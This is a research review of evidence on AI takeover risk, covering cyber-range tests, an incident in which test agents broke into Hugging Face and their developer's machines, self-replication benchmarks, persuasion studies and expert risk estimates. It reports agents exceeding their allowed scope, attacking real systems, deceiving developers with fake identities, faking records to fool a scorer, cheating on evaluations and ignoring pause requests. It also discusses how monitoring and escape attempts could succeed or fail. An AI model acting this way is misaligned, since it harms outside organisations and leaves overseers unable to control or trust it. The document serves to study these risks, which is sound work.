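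Small differences in a model's reliability at each step have a large effect on its chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 96.3 percent of the time would complete the attack in three attempts out of ten, while one that succeeded 98.4 percent of the time would complete it in six out of ten. Because a modest improvement can raise the success rate this much, one model's failures are a poor guide to what the next will do.

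Neither range had active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given them initial access to the networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had planted a way into its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and made the security stronger, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Each model had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

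| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

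GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve AISI's hardened cyber range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

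Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any passwords. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The lack of users may have made the attack harder, because real employees make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

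Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

There is a little evidence about whether anyone would notice an AI using these abilities. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which AISI let models search its own cloud systems for weaknesses. The models found some worth fixing, and a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, though a trained security team would have been a harder test.

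Zero Energy illustrates Byrnes's claim that free energy depends on the agent looking for it. GPT-5.6 Sol found no opening it could use to take over the network, while GPT-6 Astra found one in every attempt it completed.

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real browsers, phones and databases, found a smaller improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Yet in OpenAI's assessment, GPT-6 Astra gained extra privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Targets described as "hardened" evidently vary widely in difficulty,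 and Zero Energy was not the most difficult of them.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI's September 2026 simulations tested GPT-6 Astra's behavior as well as its abilities. AISI gave the model a security test with a limited set of targets and checked whether it attacked anything else. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

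GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to allow only certain local systems as targets, but the model still occasionally attacked others.

These percentages combine ability with willingness, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it could not complete such an attack or because it did not try. The people that GPT-6 Astra deceived were also simulated, and real developers might have been more suspicious. AISI's main worry about its results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt might attack more freely. AISI still considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would try such an attack outside a simulation, partly because of earlier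 incidents on live systems.

In this test and Zero Energy, AISI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the models. They are more relevant to a misaligned AI, which would look for a way around the filters or might run without them inside its developer's company.

### Persuading people

Byrnes lists persuadable people among the openings for a takeover, and most of the takeover stories require some. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

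This is a demanding comparison, and donations are better evidence than stated beliefs. But a ratio does not show how many people changed their minds, and donating is a small and respectable act. An official deciding whether to let an AI run a weapons system has much more to lose and can consult colleagues who have not spoken to the AI.

A takeover might not require persuading that official, though. Sable relies largely on unwitting helpers, and an AI can hold many conversations at once. If only one person in 10,000 agreed to an odd but well-paid request, a million conversations would still yield 100 helpers, although some of the 999,900 people who refused might report the request.

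In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI and university researchers found that training a model specifically to persuade could make it about 50 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This gives some support to Buterin's proposal that people use their own AIs to check what they hear, at least while the most persuasive arguments contain errors that a checker can find.

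### Copying itself to other computers

An AI that people could switch off would have a strong reason to run copies of itself elsewhere. AISI's RepliBench tests the abilities this would take, including getting money and computers, copying a model's files, and keeping the copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on such component tasks rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025.

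The comparison is between older and newer models in simplified settings. AISI thought an attempt to self-replicate was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that AISI saw early signs of such abilities only in tightly controlled experiments and that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

A model that can do each step of an escape may still fail to complete them all. If escape required four steps and a model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. If it could try each step three times, its chance would rise to 77 percent. The chance of escape therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices a failed attempt before the next one.

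When AISI introduced RepliBench in early 2025, models could already rent computers from cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running reliably. Identity checks, which Sable never faces, are easy to impose, although an AI could recruit a person to pass them.

### Guiding people in a laboratory

AISI found that the best AI models had far surpassed experts on its difficult biology questions. The experts, who had doctorates or equivalent experience, answered 38 percent correctly. These questions don't test whether a model can help someone do the physical work, which researchers had mostly studied with ten or fewer participants.

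*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with either AI models or the internet alone on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

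Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to AI raising it by six, which would almost double it. The AI group did better at some individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out that the models helped.

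The trial also bears on how an AI without robots might get physical work done. The novices were much like the workers Agent-5 directs in AI 2027, except that they had to decide what to ask and the AI could not watch everything they did. A superintelligence would give better instructions than a 2025 model and could hire experienced technicians, but it would still have to rely on them for manual work and wait for cells to grow.

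### Have attackers or defenders gained more?

Defenders can use AI's hacking skills too. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43, at $152 per repair. In the previous year's semifinal, teams found 37 percent.

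A repair therefore cost about as much as one of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, but a defender has to repair every flaw that would let an attacker in. The systems repaired 61 percent of the flaws. At that rate, if a network had three such flaws, the chance of repairing all three would be 23 percent.

On these tests, attackers have gained more than defenders since 2025. AI models went from completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 to solving the much harder Zero Energy every time by December. But the comparison is unfair to defenders, because DARPA's contest ended before Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra existed. None of these tests put an AI attacker against an AI defender with the same abilities. Buterin's argument suggests a test in which AISI lets a model search Zero Energy for weaknesses and repair everything it finds, then checks whether a second copy of the model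 can still get in.

Outside such tests, defenders have already benefited. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software flaws, and Paul Chichester of Britain's NCSC says the government is finding flaws that would once have taken it weeks or months to find. These counts do not show how safe the software has become. Finding 4,000 serious flaws would be an enormous gain if the software contained 5,000, but would barely hinder an attacker if it contained 500,000.

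Finding a flaw in software also does not protect anyone until its users install the repair. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) describes the NCSC's warning of a "patch wave", in which organisations will have to install many urgent updates at once. Haigh now advises them to repair flaws within hours, not days. AI can write the updates faster, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can restart its machines.

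Defenders usually get a head start. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Companies with early access to a new model have that long to use it to find security flaws before criminals can download something equally capable. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it is shrinking. A head start also would not help against a misaligned AI that was itself the most capable model.

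If AI lets attackers and defenders find the same flaws, attackers may turn to other methods. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where humans can still add something, such as attacks on physical equipment or betrayal by insiders. An AI that could persuade or pay an insider would have an advantage in the second area too.

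### From today's models to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would be at least as good as GPT-6 Astra at intellectual work, so it could also take over a network like Zero Energy. A model's failure is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum even for the models it tested, because they might have achieved more with better tools or a bigger budget. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. In AISI's separate collection of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, so those tasks could not be used to measure how much more it could do.

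Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test may not have the ability the test is meant to measure. Finding unexpected shortcuts is a useful skill for an attacker, but a particular shortcut may not exist outside the test.

Even a genuine success shows only that the weaknesses existed at the time of the test. AISI could now repair those in Zero Energy, and other organisations could look for similar ones. The test is therefore good evidence about what AI can do against current defences, but weaker evidence about what weaknesses a superintelligence would find if defenders had several years to prepare.

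When an old model fails a test, newer models may soon pass it. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, Zero Energy would have looked secure. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out that models from late 2026 help novices much more. Progress in hacking does not show that they do, because a model can practise an attack thousands of times on a computer but cannot practise laboratory work that way.

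No superintelligence exists, so a single failure by a current model cannot refute the claim that one could take over, but a series of tests could count against it. If several generations of increasingly capable models gave novices no more help in the laboratory, the obstacle would seem to be something other than intelligence, such as manual skill or the time experiments take. Luuk's model predicts obstacles of this kind. Hacking tests have so far shown the opposite, with large gains from one generation to the next. For laboratory work, one large trial is not enough to show a trend.

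## Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

AISI tested agents on imitation networks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a similar way got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published its account in August, on the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

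### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring AI agents' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from the internet and from each other.

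*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents began leaving one another messages on a shared system, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

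Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to try to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flag they already had.

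The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

One agent with a large computing budget assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents, which often delegated parts of them. The agents set up mailboxes, rules for pausing work and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, digital signatures. Some ran experiments to help the group even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one announced a risky plan but allowed only 40 seconds for objections.

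Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that large populations of AIs would cooperate. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated without any person asking them to, although OpenAI had trained its models to work together in approved settings, which probably made cooperation easier. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if a developer relies on some copies to monitor the others, they may all fail together.

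### Eight weeks from the first sign to containment

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide that they do not need to stop it. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the shared system fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests. |
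| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity. It connects them to the attack and begins to contain them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out, while OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in and about eight weeks from when its own staff first saw the behaviour. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had identified its attacker as an autonomous AI agent and gone to the police without knowing whose agent it was.

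The early signs reached people who either did not understand them or did not tell the people in charge. Better alarms would have solved only part of this problem, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that it was not running on these tests. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused some of its training.

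Hugging Face was also lucky that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know which. As a result, Hugging Face faced far fewer attackers the next day than it might have.

Other agents broke into OpenAI's own computers, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research machines. Some of them ran on a different model and used secret keys that earlier agents had left behind. AI 2027 imagines a misaligned AI in charge of its developer's security, and these agents had moved some way toward that position with no apparent plan to do so. But they still ran on chips that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. An agent that had first copied itself to other computers would have been much harder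 to stop. Even on its own machines, OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last version of the research model.

### Other tests that reached real targets

Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that in July and August agents from Anthropic and Meta also escaped their test environments and reached real organisations' systems. Cross counts five such cases, including OpenAI's, in the three companies' own disclosures.

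In a separate study that Cross cites, AISI found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. The count does not measure how serious those actions were. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and if each run carried an independent 8 percent risk, just 50 such runs would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one unauthorised action.

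In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately created conditions close to those of the July incident. It asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematical problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the test the problems supposedly came from, on 20 October. They looked for administrators' passwords and private records, and some posed as staff.

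Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline so the agents could write to its employees. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy address. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the switch and went back to the real one. The wider press reported the incident on 16 November, almost four weeks after it began.

Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. If they did, an impossible task and great persistence produced similar behaviour in two companies' models, and peculiarities of OpenAI's training cannot fully explain it. The instruction never to give up may have had much of the effect that training had in July.

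### Attacks that people directed

Hackers have begun deliberately using agents in the same way. These attacks show how many security holes current models can find, though they provide no evidence about AI systems' own goals.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services for more than two weeks. Its operator mostly sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. It ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model that is not among the most capable, and one of the flaws it exploited dated from 2013. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records in a database that still had its original password, but the researchers who found its files do not say whether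 they checked this with the victims.

In November, Google reported what was probably the first cyberattack in which AI found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), Russian-speaking hackers had agents work out which flaws new security updates repaired, then attacked French websites. Organisations that are slow to install updates are exposed to this kind of attack, so the wave of urgent updates that Britain's NCSC expects could help attackers as well as defenders.

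A third attacker failed against its main target, the AI company Perplexity. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent sent up to 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, but Perplexity's defences blocked every attempt to reach its internal systems. Perplexity's own AI agent detected the probing and alerted the security team. The attacker did get into two other companies, one through a login credential that still worked after being deleted from the company's code, and the other through an exposed demonstration system.

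Byrnes's claim about free energy is partly about flaws that only a superintelligence would find. Many of the openings in these cases were more ordinary, such as passwords left in public or software that nobody had updated for years, although OpenAI's agents also found several previously unknown flaws. Perplexity's success shows that careful organisations can hold off present agents. Their care does less to protect the world as a whole, because an attacker looking for computers or money can choose careless victims.

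### Power-seeking or a compulsion to score well?

OpenAI's agents knew that they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. One noted that an attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People disagree about why the agents acted this way.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They had an AI sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. About 60 percent mainly had this aim, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both aims are narrow, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

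On this view, training had given the models something like a compulsion to score well. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the research model's training runs, and that some earned high scores by doing so. A commenter quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compares such tests to locking someone with a drinking problem in a liquor store and then calling him a violent drunk. The commenter finds that the same kinds of model do nothing similar in everyday use. OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support this. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to break into forbidden systems could fall more than 100-fold.

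Other evidence fits the compulsion less well. In the same sorting, 66 of the 100 agents also wanted access or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the "collective". An agent that cared only about its own score would not give it up for others. But many of the agents that gave up their scores believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

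The two explanations overlap. Access to more computers helps with almost any goal, including a high score, so an agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The risk of a takeover depends on whether the agent stops once it has what it wants. The July incident cannot settle this, because the agents never believed that their scores were safe. OpenAI could learn more by giving the same model solvable tasks, telling it exactly how the scorer works, and leaving a message board within reach. If the agents still collected passwords, the compulsion to score well would not explain it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, but this investigation's scope did not include that question.

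If the agents were acting on a compulsion, obvious remedies include removing impossible tasks and rewarding models for saying that they are stuck. OpenAI says it is now training its models to say so. A more capable system with the same compulsion could still be very dangerous, because the surest way to a high score might be to take over the computer that calculates it and stop people from taking it back. But a system that could get its score by some harmless form of cheating would have no reason to fight anyone.

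If the agents wanted power more generally, a more capable successor would have reason to behave well until it was sure it could take power. Incidents might then become rarer as the danger grew. Two years without incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that their models had learned to hide it, and people could not tell which from the number of incidents alone.

The agents in July did little to hide from people. They faked parts of about 7 percent of the records that investigators examined, but the fakes the investigators found were small experiments aimed at deceiving the scorer. The investigators had only six days on site to read more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out.

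The incident also offers some evidence on Davidson's suggestion that a misaligned AI might betray the others to humans. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. However, nobody had offered them a reward for doing so, and some wrote that they saw no way to reach anyone.

### The incidents nobody noticed

A list of known incidents leaves out undetected cases, and nobody knows what share of cases developers detect. If they detect half, the five that Cross counted imply about ten in total, and if they detect one in ten, there have been about 50.

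The way these cases came to light suggests that quiet incidents and careful hackers are easy to miss. OpenAI's agents overloaded a system until it failed, and the company still took another two weeks to understand what they were doing. Researchers discovered the telecom attack because the hacker had left the agent's files open to the public, and Perplexity found the other two victims of the hacker who had attacked it in the same way.

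The list is unrepresentative in the other direction too. Most of the incidents without a malicious operator happened in tests of hacking ability, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents break into systems during ordinary work. AI companies also have unusually detailed records of what their agents did, which makes incidents easier to reconstruct there than elsewhere.

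None of these agents was close to being a superintelligence, so, as with AISI's tests, their failures are weaker evidence than their successes about what one could do. People caught these agents partly because they were noisy, wasted days on a check that did not exist and depended on computers that their developers could switch off. A superintelligence might also depend on such computers at first, but it would have little reason to share the other weaknesses. If an AI ever took control permanently, people could not record it alongside these contained incidents.

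Developers could estimate what share of escapes they miss by staging harmless ones without telling their security teams. If a company staged 20 and its staff noticed 15, it could estimate that it misses about a quarter of similar attempts. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of escape the company had thought to stage.

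## Expert estimates of the risk

AI has never taken over a society, so nobody can calculate the probability by counting past cases. Forecasters have to use judgement to combine arguments, test results and incidents, and few explain how they do it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is an exception. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divides one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence.

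| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% |
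| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called the resulting 5 percent "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

The fifth premise comes closest to the claim that takeover would be easy. Someone who thinks humanity could hardly resist might set it near 1, which would raise the total to about 13 percent. That person would still think takeover unlikely, because the other 87 percent comes almost entirely from doubts about the first four premises, which concern whether anyone builds such systems and whether they turn against people.

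Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise does not apply directly to a superintelligence, because his argument also covers weaker systems. The premise also assumes that these systems have already done enormous damage, which would give governments a reason to act. Byrnes's superintelligence arrives without such a warning, so someone could accept Carlsmith's estimate for the systems he describes and give a much higher probability for the one Byrnes describes.

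The first two premises look much more likely to be true in late 2026 than they did in 2021. If both are certain and the other four keep their original probabilities, the overall estimate is about 10 percent. An estimate can therefore double because AI has improved, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about alignment or how well people would resist.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also produce a total that is too low. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, there would be evidence that people were bad at controlling them, and the fifth premise would look more likely than it does today. A reader who judges each premise only on today's evidence will miss this. Carlsmith discusses such problems in an appendix and says his argument covers only one version of the worry.

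### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. The first was about why AI might try to take over. He argued that developers are already in an escalating conflict with their own systems. Christiano and Wiblin said the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. They said the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

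The evidence from July cannot show whether the agents had only a compulsion to score well, so this part of Christiano's argument depends on how he expects agents' behaviour to change as models improve.

The second lecture was about why an AI that tried to disempower humanity might succeed. Christiano listed advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. These systems would outnumber Karnofsky's 300 million, and each would be more capable.

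He expects AI research to speed itself up before then. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, compared with one half two months earlier, but said the data behind this deserved little confidence. He also said three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check what may be the best evidence for this step.

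Christiano opened the lectures by saying that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave no probability for that claim, and said that any figure would be subjective because there is no quantitative model of such an event and no class of similar events to compare it with. He said the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect developers to go as fast as possible, but he still considers it exceptionally high with realistic policy responses.

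In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Those figures allow for whatever people actually do. They are not directly comparable with his 50 percent estimate two months later, which has no stated deadline and applies only to the fastest possible development.

The two September figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the 15 percent total leaves a risk of about 11.5 percent over the next two years, or nearly 6 percent a year. That fits his November remark that much of the risk lies further out, although he also sees a material risk within six to 12 months.

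A third estimate comes from Paul Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarised him as giving a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is an estimate of what AI could do. A takeover would also require the system to seek power and overcome human efforts to stop it.

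### Other people's numbers

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent, but warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

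Some people who work at AI companies give similar figures for extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low. But Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters he sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction, a level he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

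| Who | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | No stated period, if developers go as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
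| Hinton, in the interview | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | No stated period | At least 10% |

Readers cannot tell from the table who is most worried, because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction could give a 60 percent chance of disempowerment over the same period. Readers also cannot convert Hinton's 30-year figure into a three-year one without knowing when he expects the danger to come. Byrnes's forecast of when his new kind of AI will arrive does not belong in the table because it is not an estimate of risk.

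These experts also influence one another. After hearing Christiano, Hinton called the possibility of a takeover within 18 months terrifying and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it. If Hinton now raises his own estimate, it will not be fully independent of Christiano's.

Prominent sceptics seldom give numerical estimates. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed the fears as "complete nonsense", according to Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*. Gerstner stands to gain if people believe him. Infobae reports Gizmodo's observation that a sense of urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Hubinger's warning, by contrast, does not help promote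 his employer's product.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who have not made a career of warning about AI or of dismissing the warnings. The largest recent one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the experiments and incidents described above. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

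AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 percent. The question had no deadline. It also combined disempowerment with extinction, so it is unclear from the answers how many respondents expect people to survive without being in charge.

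The doubling of the median may have depended on a small share of respondents. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if two respondents in a hundred had said 5 percent instead of 10, the median might have stayed at 5 percent.

The low response rate is a larger problem. If the 90 percent who did not reply would have given an average estimate of 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 percent, but if they were more worried and would have averaged 25 percent, it would be about 24 percent. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruited from.

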